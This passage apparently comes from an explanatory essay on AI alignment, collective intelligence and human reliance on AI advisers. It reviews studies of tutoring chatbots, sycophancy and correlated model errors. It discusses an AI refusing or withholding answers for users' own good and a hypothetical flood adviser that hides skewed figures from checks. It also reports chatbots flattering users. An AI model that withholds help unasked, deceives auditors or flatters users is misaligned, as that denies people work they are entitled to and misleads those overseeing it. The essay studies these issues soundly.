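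Hadfield wants AI agents that can learn such rules, training that rewards a model for justifying its behaviour in ways that hold up in public debate, and juries of ordinary people to oversee models. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, she and her co-authors call the ability to learn such rules normative competence. An agent has it if it can notice that others are punishing something, work out which behaviour it is, and adjust. *NormGym* (2026) tests this by placing a newcomer with its own task in a simulated community that has an unstated rule, such as which group may use which seats. The newcomer has to infer the rule from the others' behaviour and the public penalties they receive.

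The test measures whether an agent can discover a rule, and the rule may be arbitrary or bad. In a society that punished people for sheltering runaway slaves, a normatively competent agent would have learned to turn the runaways away. Hadfield's first proposal therefore makes AI only as good as the society around it. Juries and public justification could help people challenge a bad rule, but only if the people it harms get a hearing.

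Takahashi (2026), in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, goes furthest and redefines alignment as extending human society's capacity to detect errors, choose which to act on, and coordinate its response, without letting AI dominate. He argues that nobody can see every kind of error from their own view of the world, so disagreement often carries information. In the flood case, an engineer might see only that the buyout is cheapest, while a resident sees that it would break up a community. Takahashi would have the adviser set out several options, with the errors each would hide or make worse, and leave the choice to people. He also wants the people affected to help design such systems from the start. He thinks public consultation often lets through only the complaints that already fit the designers' way of thinking.

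Takahashi's paper is purely theoretical. He also makes the joint view true by definition, because he defines alignment in terms of a society's capacity to correct its errors, which is a large part of its collective intelligence. Someone who prefers a narrower definition can agree with all of his advice and still say that he has described good institutions rather than alignment.

### A second problem

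The main reply from the separable view is that all of this shows there is a second problem, not that the two problems are the same. Some writers who take gradual disempowerment very seriously also describe it as a second problem. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* calls it a major part of the danger even in worlds that would have survived the other threats from AI, and its author knows of no good solution. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, has said that the skills the two problems require "might be somewhat disjoint", although he also thought that gradual disempowerment might be a subset or an extension of alignment.

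"One problem" can have four meanings. It is easy to agree that aligning AI and improving collective intelligence share a goal, but that does little to settle whether they are one problem. Their methods overlap only in part. People who oversee central banks and people who oversee AI both have to judge decisions made with more knowledge than they have, but as the commenter's list shows, many of an AI researcher's tools don't work on institutions.

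Writers define "aligned" differently. Kulveit and colleagues call any system, whether an AI or an economy, aligned to the degree that it satisfies what people want. This definition gives AI systems and institutions a common property, but people still have to align each one. Hadfield connects them more closely, because in her account institutions produce the standard that an AI has to meet. Even so, an AI could learn a flawed society's rules perfectly without fixing the society's flaws.

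The remaining possibility is that the two problems depend on each other in practice. The argument from institutions gives good reasons to think that aligned AI isn't enough for a good future. But the joint view also requires that people can't get aligned AI without better institutions, and the evidence for that is thinner. OpenAI's failure to pass on its own staff's warning and commercial pressure to move fast both suggest that a badly run organisation is more likely to release a misaligned system. Still, a careful company in a badly governed country might build aligned AI. And if Douglas is right that a capable enough society could put off alignment indefinitely, people could solve the problem of collective intelligence without solving alignment.

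The two problems are separate only while people still do most of the work inside institutions. A minister with a thousand officials and one AI adviser can dismiss the adviser and carry on. But if AI agents replace the officials, whether the ministry serves the public depends mostly on whether the agents are aligned and whom they answer to.

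## When it is reasonable to depend on AI for beliefs, and what dependence does to a group

Ministers already take their officials' word for most things, and patients take their doctors'. A minister whose officials are AI agents has to do the same. Whether dependence on AI is a new kind of problem depends on what makes it reasonable to rely on human officials and doctors.

### Trusting an expert one cannot check

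In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig noted that he believed smoking causes lung cancer without having any of the evidence himself. Suppose Ann has studied a question and has good evidence for her answer. Ben hasn't studied it, but he has good reason to think Ann has. Hardwig argued that Ben has a good reason to accept Ann's answer, even though his reason adds nothing to the evidence for it. He concluded that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself," because nobody has the time or talent to investigate everything. If Ben insisted on working everything out himself, his beliefs would be cruder and less reliable.

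Ben can ask other experts about Ann, but then he is relying on them. Experts rely on one another in the same way, even within their own fields. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it.

Two of Hardwig's conditions are hard for an AI adviser to meet. One is that a chain of trust has to end with somebody who has the evidence. When the flooding city's adviser summarises published hydrology, the chain runs through it to the hydrologists. When it reports a simulation that no person has examined, the chain ends with the adviser. Hardwig also allowed laypeople to reject an expert who is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. He thought bad faith did less damage among experts, because they can test each other's arguments and will expose the culprit. If human experts can't follow an AI's reasoning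 either, nobody can test its arguments for bad faith in this way.

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that an AI can't be the end of the chain. On this account, knowledge requires an ability to reflect on why a claim is well founded, and language models only pass on, fairly reliably, what people have already established. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), who all work at Google, set that question aside in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* and focus on what a system does. On their view, an AI that reliably tracks the truth and behaves honestly can deserve trust whatever goes on inside it. Their standard is more useful for the council. People reasonably believe a thermometer, even though it can't reflect on its reading, because somebody has checked thermometers of that kind. The council needs a similar check on its adviser.

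### Goldman's five tests

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third-party appraisals (including credentials), signs of bias, and track records. He had human experts in mind, and some of his tests work much better on AI than others do.

A layperson can sometimes follow an expert's argument and check its premises, as when the council looks up a maintenance cost in an engineering report. Otherwise, the layperson can watch how experts respond to each other. Goldman thinks that an expert who answers every objection, when the opponent can't, probably knows more. He warns that speed and polish are poor signs of knowledge, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have them too. Language models produce a quick, fluent reply to nearly any objection,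 even when they are wrong, so their performance in an argument is weak evidence of what they know. Having two models debate each other restores some of the contrast Goldman was looking for, but people who judged such debates in Carro and colleagues' experiments did only slightly better than chance.

AI advisers probably do worst on agreement. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, even though they are all exactly as reliable as he is. To see why, suppose that X and Y both accept a claim H. The weight of X's opinion is the ratio

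P(X accepts H | H is true) / P(X accepts H | H is false)

To take account of Y as well, one multiplies this by

P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, and H is true) / P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, and H is false)

If Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement is no evidence that X is right. For it to be evidence, Y must be more likely to agree when X is right, but Y doesn't have to be fully independent of X.

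Suppose the adviser gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right, and the council starts with even odds on one of them. The adviser's answer moves the odds to 4 to 1 in favor of that answer. If a second model is equally accurate, makes independent errors and agrees, the odds rise to 16 to 1, leaving about a 6% chance that both are wrong. If the second model is a copy of the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1 and the chance of error at 20%. If the second model agrees 90% of the time when the first is right and 45% of the time when it is wrong, its agreement raises the odds to 8 to 1, leaving an 11% chance of error.

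Real models seem to be somewhere between copies and independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Picking among the wrong answers at random would have produced 33%. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions. Possible causes include overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and a shared basic design. Some of the answers had probably leaked into the training data, which makes the figures harder to interpret.

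*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that nobody can call such agreement excessive without first deciding how much to expect, and that the result also depends on the choice of models and questions. Many models get hard questions wrong, so some shared errors may be due to the questions and not to similarity between the models. That is a fair defence of the developers, but it doesn't help the council, because if a misleading question leads both models to the same wrong answer, their agreement is misleading whatever the cause.

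Third parties vouch for human experts by granting degrees and licences. For an AI, the nearest equivalents are test scores and safety evaluations, which the developer often publishes itself. Marchal and colleagues want experts to test AI agents against agreed standards of competence in each field before the agents act as authorities there. The council could also ask a second AI to appraise the first one's argument, but the appraisal may depend on who the second AI is told made the argument. In tests reported in Loi (2026), *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, GPT-6 Sol rated the strength of a national-security argument at an average of 0.36 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to the anti-war group CODEPINK, and 0.64 when the prompt attributed it to the College Republicans. For a civil-rights argument, the same two names made almost no difference. Some other models showed much smaller effects.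 Loi thinks an AI should still consider sources, since who makes a claim is evidence when nobody can check the claim directly. The problem is that a score meant to measure the argument also reflects a judgement about its source.

Goldman's test for bias also includes checking the source. He cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A layperson can often find out who paid for a report, and can find out who built an AI. Sycophancy is harder to spot, because the bias favours whoever is asking. The mayor and her main opponent could consult the same adviser, each feel confirmed in their views, and notice nothing wrong unless they compared answers.

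Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of whether to trust an expert. Someone who can't predict an eclipse can still check an astronomer's prediction by going outside on the day. An AI is unusually easy to test this way because people can ask it thousands of questions in an afternoon. But its record will look too good if the test answers leaked into its training data, and the record covers only questions whose answers are already known. The adviser's claims about rare floods could take fifty years to test, and the developer will have replaced it long before then. So the council has good grounds for relying on the adviser's forecast of next week's river level, but much weaker grounds for relying on its estimate of a hundred-year flood.

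### How better-informed people can make a worse group

Even when each person is right to rely on an adviser, the group may suffer. Suppose 101 residents vote on a factual question, such as whether the low wall would hold back a flood as large as the worst on record. Each resident has a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. The binomial formula gives the chance that the majority is right:

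P = Σ C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101 − k), summed from k = 51 to k = 101

C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k residents out of 101. The sum is about 0.98. The majority does far better than any single resident because individual errors mostly cancel.

If every resident instead adopts the answer of the same adviser, which is right 80% of the time, each resident's accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. But the vote now consists of 101 copies of one opinion, so the majority's accuracy falls from about 98% to 80%.

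The majority becomes less accurate well before everybody defers. Suppose 20 residents follow the adviser and 81 judge for themselves. If the adviser is right, the correct side needs only 31 of the other 81 votes, which it is almost certain to get. If the adviser is wrong, the correct side needs 51 of the 81, which happens about a third of the time. The majority is therefore right about 87% of the time (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.34). The figure is 96% with 10 residents deferring and 81% with 30, and once 51 defer, the other votes cannot change the result.

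In effect, 20 deferring residents give the adviser 20 votes. When errors are independent, the best weight for an opinion is the logarithm of the odds that it is right, so the adviser should count for only ln(4) / ln(1.5), or about 3.4 ordinary residents. Adding it to the vote with that weight would raise the group's accuracy by about half a percentage point.

The calculation assumes that the question has a right answer, that the residents are equally able, and that their errors are independent. With other numbers, deferring can be better. A council of nine people with the same ability would be right only 73% of the time by majority vote, so it would gain from adopting the adviser's answer. It takes 17 such people to match the adviser. Even 101 residents would do worse than the adviser if each were right less than about 54% of the time, and if a popular misconception lowered that to 45%, the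 majority would be right only about 16% of the time. An adviser that was right more than 98% of the time would beat the original 101. Real neighbours read the same newspapers and talk to each other, so their errors are correlated too, and a real group has less to lose by deferring than the example suggests.

### What is good for a user and what is good for a society

Marchal and colleagues argue that AI systems should serve people's epistemic goals, which concern knowledge and understanding. They distinguish the goals of individuals from those of societies. An individual's goals can conflict, as when someone wants an answer now but also wants to understand the subject in the long run. Marchal and colleagues suggest that AI should give more weight to the long-term goal. For instance, before offering to turn a student's notes into an essay, the AI could ask what the student thinks of how the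 notes are structured.

A society might want to protect a shared body of well-supported knowledge, or to include kinds of knowledge it has neglected, and its members will disagree about both. Marchal and colleagues think people could at least agree on procedure, namely that systems that organise a society's knowledge should be transparent, accountable and open to revision, and that no single company or government should own them.

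Marchal and colleagues also discuss a user who wants to explore the flat-earth theory in depth. Doing exactly what this user wants could help spread a falsehood. They propose that, except in dangerous cases, the AI should add the missing context and leave the choice to the user.

The residents' vote shows that the two kinds of goals can conflict even when everyone wants only the truth. Each resident is more likely to be right by adopting the adviser's answer, but the group becomes less accurate when they all do. This is much like the overfished stock, where each owner gained by catching more. An adviser intent-aligned with every resident separately could still cause this loss of accuracy. The adviser could ask residents for their own opinion before giving its answer, but a resident in a hurry might switch to one that doesn't ask.

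### When better AI discourages reasoning

The vote treats people's abilities as fixed, but dependence may change them. Hila describes an "AI-performance-reasoning trade-off", in which people have less incentive to reason through a task themselves as models get better. Each user gets a quick answer but gives up some understanding. Hila expects that when enough people do this, the standards of whole professions will fall, and newcomers will then learn the lower standards. Models would get worse too, because they learn from what people have worked out. Hila is worried that there will be fewer and fewer beliefs that anybody can justify, which is a different problem from beliefs becoming too fixed, as in the lock-in hypothesis.

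Hila also suggests that the process might correct itself, because people would again have a reason to think for themselves if the supply of reliable knowledge stagnated. Hila makes this argument without a formal model, but a small one can show when the correction would work.

Let K be the amount of knowledge in a field that people have checked and still understand, with K = 1 before AI arrives. Each year a share d of it goes out of date or is lost when people retire. Let s be the share of people who still reason problems through. They replace the lost knowledge in proportion to their numbers:

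K next year = (1 − d) × K + d × s

People reason less when AI seems more reliable. If R is its apparent reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, and c is how strongly people respond to it, then

s = 1 − c × R

In the long run, K settles at the same value as s. Suppose the AI's real reliability equals K, because it learns from what people know. If people can see how reliable it is, then R = K, and K settles at 1 / (1 + c), which is about 0.56 when c = 0.8. The field loses nearly half of its knowledge, but people return to reasoning as they see the AI make more mistakes, before the rest is lost. If the answers look as good as ever and nobody notices the decline, R stays at 1 and K settles at 1 − c, which is 0.2. K falls to zero only if everyone stops reasoning, which happens if c = 1 and the AI always looks perfect, or if people lose the skill so completely that they can't start again.

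These numbers are invented, and finding a realistic value for c would take experiments on how much skill people lose. The model also leaves out knowledge that AI adds. Hila's premise that language models only pass on what people have established looks weaker now that Chen and colleagues' agents have found training methods that beat researchers' ideas. If AI can make such discoveries in many fields, it could stay reliable even as human understanding declines. Medical researchers could then have cures for more diseases than ever, even if few of them could explain why the treatments work. Hila would still call that a loss of knowledge, though it might not matter to patients.

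### Telling whether an adviser is aligned

In the model, the outcome depended on whether people could see that the AI was getting worse. Misalignment can also be hard to see. A flood adviser that hides its skewed figures in a simulation nobody can examine will pass every check that an honest one would pass. Like the guru's followers, the council learns nothing from evidence that is equally likely whether its adviser is honest or dishonest. If it began by thinking there was a 10% chance that the adviser was dishonest, it should still think so after a year of satisfactory service.

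People who can't check an AI therefore can't tell whether it is aligned. This connects the two problems in practice, but it doesn't make them one by definition, because the honest adviser is aligned whether or not anyone knows it. If the honest and misaligned advisers can't be told apart, a council has no good reason to choose the honest one, and a developer can't fix the misaligned one. Dependence may also make checking harder over time if people lose the skills they need to notice a fault.

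Someone who thinks the problems are separate can reply that this kind of dependence is ordinary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* quotes the philosopher C. A. J. Coady, who points out that many of us have never seen a baby born or examined the circulation of the blood. Commuters cross bridges without checking the engineering because they trust that engineers followed proper standards and that somebody enforces them. Outside auditors could similarly check AI systems on everyone's behalf.

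This could work well if the audits are good. Suppose an audit catches 70% of dishonest advisers and wrongly fails 5% of honest ones. If an adviser passes, the council's suspicion that the adviser is dishonest should fall from 10% to about 3.4%. Passing a second audit of the same quality, with independent errors, would bring it down to about 1.1%. But if the second team only repeats the first team's tests and gets the same results, the suspicion should stay at about 3.4%.

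Marchal and colleagues propose that an AI agent should be able to give auditors a record of the evidence and tools it used, how it weighed conflicting sources, and what would show its conclusion to be wrong. They also want the public to help decide how much error is acceptable before anyone relies on such systems in medicine or law. They concede that the reasoning current models write down may be a rationalisation and not a faithful record of how they reached an answer. Methods for looking inside a model might solve this, but they may not work on the largest models.

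The reply does show that ordinary people don't have to check AI themselves. They can judge the auditors instead, and Goldman's tests work better on auditors than on an AI, because auditors are people with qualifications, funders and careers that others can look into. But the auditors have to be able to do the checking, and nobody understands advanced AI nearly as well as engineers understand why bridges fail. Auditors who need AI to do much of their analysis, as the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in did, also have to find out whether they can trust that AI.

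An audit also cannot replace the independent judgements that made the residents' majority so accurate. It might confirm that the adviser is right 80% of the time, but if all 101 residents adopt the adviser's answer, their vote will be right only 80% of the time instead of 98%.

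## What experiments show about AI's effect on human judgement

An AI adviser can be worth relying on and still make its users worse at thinking for themselves. Researchers usually test for this by giving people AI help with a task and then taking it away. Whether users can tell that their reasoning has weakened matters most to the question of one problem or two. If they rate a system as helpful while it weakens their reasoning, satisfying users and improving their judgement are different goals, and a developer who trains on ratings is pursuing only the first.

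### A chatbot and a tutor in the same school

In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues report a randomised trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, the pupils practised on exercises, and they then sat a closed-book exam with very similar problems. Each class practised in one of three ways. Some classes had only their notes and textbook. Some had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. Its instructions also included the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

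The textbook group scored 28% on the practice problems. Pupils with GPT Base scored 14 percentage points higher (a 48% improvement), and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 36 points higher (a 127% improvement). In the exam, where nobody had AI, the textbook group scored 32%, the GPT Base pupils scored 5.4 points lower (17% worse), and the GPT Tutor pupils did about as well as the textbook group. Given the margins of error, the loss from GPT Base could plausibly be anything from 3% to 30%, and the effect of GPT Tutor anything from a 9% loss to a 7% gain. GPT Tutor therefore seems to have prevented most of the harm, but pupils who used it apparently learned no more than the textbook group, despite scoring more than twice as high in practice.

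Pupils who used GPT Base did not think they had done worse in the exam or learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better. A satisfaction survey would therefore have missed the harm from GPT Base and shown a benefit from GPT Tutor that did not exist.

GPT-4 also often got these problems wrong. When Bastani and colleagues sent GPT Base the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", it was right only 51% of the time. They compared problems it usually got right with those it usually got wrong, and concluded that its mistakes were not the main cause. They think pupils used the chatbot as a crutch and never properly engaged with the material.

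### When the answers are correct

Later experiments support that explanation. In the first experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), 354 adults recruited online worked through 12 fraction problems, some of them with a GPT-5 assistant that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. Liu and colleagues treat a skip as giving up, since nobody lost money by answering wrongly.

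In that experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but a person who couldn't do fractions could pass that test by asking the AI. In a second experiment, with 667 people, they tested everyone before the AI was available. The gap shrank to six points (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping (10% against 7%) was no longer statistically significant. The six-point gap is the better estimate. It is about a fifth of a standard deviation, similar to the loss from GPT Base, and it appeared after about 15 minutes.

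The 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers did worst, solving 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. But people chose for themselves how to use the AI, so this difference doesn't establish that hints are safe and answers are harmful. Those who said they had not used it at all solved 89%, well above the control group, which had no access to AI. People who choose not to use an available AI are presumably more motivated than most, and a pretest of three easy fraction problems wouldn't detect that.

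In the logic-puzzle experiment from *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was removed. The people who asked may already have differed from those who didn't, which could explain the result.

AI help can also teach. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people in which mathematics help written by ChatGPT produced a learning gain of 17%, compared with 1.85% for people who got no help. This is compatible with the Turkish result because the control group there had their notes and textbook, and AI help can be much better than no help but still worse than doing the work with those materials.

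### Programmers and doctors

Learning to program with AI is harder to study because the skill takes years to acquire. Liu and colleagues list a 2026 trial by Shen and Tamkin among those limited by small samples. The larger studies are observational. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Nothing on the site stops people from using AI, but two international student competitions ban it and supervise entrants in person, so Yao checked which Codeforces users got into them. The patterns were consistent with the competitions admitting people who used AI to supplement their practice and excluding people who used it to replace practice. Two programmers could therefore produce equally good work with AI and have quite different skills. However, the users who got into the competitions may have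 been more diligent to begin with.

*Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) is based on interviews with 13 junior software developers, most of whom said they learned less deeply with AI than by reading and trial and error. Some had made rules for themselves, such as never using a function they didn't understand. Unlike the Turkish pupils, these developers thought they learned less with AI, but they were describing their learning from memory and nobody tested them.

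All of these people were learners, who may never acquire a skill if AI does the work. The evidence on whether experts lose skills they already have is weaker. The best-known example is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. Liu and colleagues classify it as correlational, so something other than AI may explain a change in the doctors' performance. Concern about skill loss is older in aviation. Bastani and colleagues mention that the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended that pilots use autopilot less because they relied on it too much.

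### Flattery

A student who asks an AI for an answer may know they would learn more by working it out. Someone who asks whether they behaved badly in an argument usually wants an outside view, but a sycophantic AI repeats the view they already hold.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) begins by measuring how common sycophancy is. Across 11 language models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models were also given 2,000 Reddit posts in which people described a dispute and asked whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

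Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in such a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and another to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified.

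People who got the supportive version felt more strongly that they were in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support.

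Yet participants preferred the supportive version. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted it more, and in the live chats they were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Many called it objective or fair. Telling people a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce the effect of the flattery, so a warning label probably wouldn't help much.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took a neutral reply as approval. The results therefore don't separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism. This matters most for the real conflicts, which the researchers chose because they were ambiguous. Some of the people who talked to the critical chatbot may have been in the right and become too ready to apologise. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm to judgement, because there the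 flattery moved people away from a verdict that many others had reached. In all three experiments, the researchers measured what people intended to do after one conversation, not whether their friendships suffered.

Even with these limits, the ratings show a problem with training. RLHF rewards whatever raters prefer, including flattery, and Cheng and colleagues think it has likely already made chatbots more flattering.

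### Persuasion, and right advice for the wrong reasons

AI can change people's minds as well as flatter them. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) report that AI systems out-persuade expert humans. This ability could help or harm, because people can be persuaded of true things as well as false ones. Cheng and colleagues cite work by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) in which conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Evidence that an AI persuades better than a person doesn't show whether it will lead people toward true or false beliefs, and a person who ends up with a truer belief may still be no better at forming the next one.

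One protection would be to look at an adviser's reasons as well as its conclusions. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tested whether people do this. They gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare a work presentation. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. For someone who values caring for others above achievement, the first adviser said to go to the party, because being there shows that you care. The second also said to go, but because it would be good for your reputation. The third said to stay home, because caring for a friend over the long run means not overextending yourself.

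When asked which adviser they would consult, people chose the one that argued from their own values to the opposite decision 40% of the time. They chose the one that shared both their values and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that reached their decision for reasons they didn't share 29% of the time. So people don't always want an AI to agree with them, which is more encouraging than the research on flattery. But when two advisers recommended the same thing, participants showed no clear preference for the one whose reasons they shared. This is worrying because an adviser's reasons help to predict its future advice. For example, an adviser that recommends going to a party because it will help your reputation will tell you to skip the party of a friend who has no influence.

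In this experiment, "right" advice means only advice that fitted a person's questionnaire answers. The choices were hypothetical, and Park and colleagues did not measure whether anybody followed the advice. When participants later picked advisers for new tasks without seeing their replies first, they did not clearly favour any of the three.

People say that reasons matter to them. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 Americans to choose between equally accurate AI systems. In 5 of 16 areas, including moral advice and bail decisions, most wanted the system that reasons as a thoughtful person would. An AI that reasons like its user is easier to follow, but it will tend to make the same mistakes, so its agreement is weaker evidence that the user is right.

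### Alignment failures or product faults

Someone who holds the joint view can point out that the damage doesn't show in the AI's output. If GPT-5 tells a user that 5/6 − 1/3 is 1/2, an evaluator reading the transcript will see a correct and polite answer. The harm appears only when somebody tests the user afterwards without the AI. If people value being able to think for themselves, a chatbot that weakens this ability is not aligned with their values, and a developer can detect this only by measuring human reasoning.

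On the separable view, these are ordinary product faults. Developers have to study users over time to find them, but they don't have to solve the general problem of improving human reasoning before they can fix them. GPT Tutor is good evidence for this view. It ran on the same model as GPT Base, and a different set of instructions removed most of the harm without anyone first having to make the pupils better at reasoning. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* similarly concludes that AI mentoring can support disadvantaged students' learning if its design forbids doing their work for them. Developers could also fix flattery this way, by testing how often a model endorses bad behaviour before they release it.

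But GPT Tutor had advantages that it wouldn't have elsewhere. Teachers had written solutions and lists of common mistakes for its problems, staff in the classroom made sure that nobody opened another application, and GPT Base, the alternative, was wrong half the time. Bastani and colleagues also took account of how often GPT Base made mistakes on each problem. Their estimates imply that on problems it never got wrong, GPT Base raised practice scores by about 36 points, slightly more than GPT Tutor's 34. A present-day chatbot would rarely get school mathematics wrong, so pupils who wanted good practice scores would no longer have a reason to prefer GPT Tutor.

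A better AI product helps only if people use it. *Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning* describes a Chilean university that promoted its own chatbot. More students used it, but their midterm results did not improve, possibly because they already had plenty of other AI tools. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces will reduce AI flattery, because flattery brings users back, and they want regulators to require audits before release.

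The separable view therefore seems right that developers can correct these faults without first improving anyone's reasoning. But the people harmed often can't see the harm and sometimes prefer the system that causes it, so pressure to correct it has to come from schools, regulators or unusually conscientious companies. As in the argument from institutions, the two problems depend on each other in practice.

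### When helping means refusing

GPT Tutor protected learning by refusing the request that pupils made most often of the chatbot it was compared with. Any AI meant to improve its user's reasoning will sometimes have to refuse requests too, and this seems to conflict with doing what the user wants. Liu and colleagues complain that current assistants help "without ever saying no", except for safety reasons, while a good mentor knows when not to help.

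People can ask the same question and want different things. A pupil who types "What is the answer?" wants the answer, and probably also wants to pass the exam. In the Turkish trial, pupils' practice scores also counted towards their grades, so they had a reason to ask for the answer. An accountant who already understands fractions may ask the same question and want only the answer, so refusing to give it would be bad service.

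One solution is to let people decide in advance. A student could turn on a study mode in September that has the AI hold back answers until the exam. When the AI refuses in November, it is following the student's earlier instruction, so it can still be intent-aligned without substituting its own judgement for the student's. But the student can turn the mode off just when it is useful, and people who haven't noticed that they are learning less have no reason to turn it on.

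Someone else could decide for them, as the school did. Most people accept that teachers may withhold answers from children, but most adults have no such teacher, and a company that made the choice for hundreds of millions of them would exercise a great deal of power over how they think.

The remaining possibility is for the AI to judge each case itself, which creates a safety problem. If the flood adviser withholds its estimate so that the councillors will reason for themselves, they can't tell whether it did so for that reason or because the estimate is embarrassing. An AI that has learned to overrule people for their own good can also use that as an excuse whenever it does something they didn't ask for. So it should at least say that it is withholding something, and provide it if the user insists. Many users will insist, which would lose some of the benefit. Some might remain, because people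 in the logic-puzzle experiment asked for less help when help cost them more, and having to ask twice is a small deterrent.

Flattery is easier to deal with, because an honest reply withholds only praise. But the AI must still judge who was right, and moral disputes have no established answers to check that judgement against. A chatbot that criticises everybody, like the one in the experiments, is no more useful than one that praises everybody. The choices Park and colleagues recorded suggest that people will tolerate disagreement, and may even seek it out, when it starts from something they care about.

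### From individuals to societies

None of these experiments measured AI's effect on a whole society. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a gap between two kinds of evidence. Controlled experiments can show whether people are gaining or losing a skill, but only on a small scale. Companies' usage records cover enormous numbers of people, but they show what people do with AI, not what they could do without it. The paper does not claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale.

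Data on how often people hand over their judgement have a similar weakness. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they had talked to an AI instead of a person about something serious, but we can't tell from this how many let the AI decide. People do seem to distinguish between consulting an AI and letting it decide. When Park and colleagues offered the three advisers for six new tasks, such as answering an apology or screening job candidates, participants rejected all three 12% of the time for advice and 38% of the time for acting on their behalf. The assistants were imaginary, though, which made them easy to refuse, and a busy person may accept a real one.

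The experiments also don't show how losses add up over time. A six-point drop after 15 minutes could grow with years of use. It could also fade within a day, or partly reflect annoyance at losing a tool without warning. Even a lasting loss might not matter much if the AI were always available and always right, but it would matter a great deal to a council that needs to notice when its adviser is wrong.

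Effects on individuals can also combine in different ways. Suppose two neighbours quarrel over a fence, and each has a chatbot that takes their side. Both become surer that they are right, and they can no longer reach a compromise that was possible before. Across a whole town, this kind of flattery would make bargaining harder, but it might cancel out in a vote on a question of fact because it pushes people in opposite directions. Persuasion by a single popular model would push everyone the same way, and a majority vote can't correct errors that people share. An experiment that measured each person separately could find effects of the same size in both cases.

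Societies can respond in ways that people in an experiment can't, such as with supervised exams and rules about autopilot. They can also lose things that nobody is measuring. In 12 of the 13 interviews in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, junior developers no longer asked senior colleagues how to write something, because the AI answered those questions. This saves each junior time, but a senior developer who doesn't hear the questions may not find out what the juniors have misunderstood. An experiment with one person and one chatbot would not detect that loss.

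## Whether AI can improve group reasoning, and whether it must be aligned first

AI can also help people reason together by passing information between members of a group, checking what they tell each other, or drafting a compromise. If only an aligned AI can do this well, improving collective intelligence with AI has to wait for alignment. If an AI that nobody fully trusts can do some of this work, people can start now, and those working on alignment may reason better as a result.

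### The Habermas Machine

The best-known result is two years old and came from a much weaker language model than today's. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a mediator called the Habermas Machine. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people will come to agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

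A group of about five people gets a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each member privately writes a short opinion. One language model drafts many possible group statements. Another, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a ranked-choice voting rule uses those predictions to pick the most promising ones. The members rank these and write criticisms of the winner. The system writes new drafts in response, and the members rank those too, then choose between the old winner and the new one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

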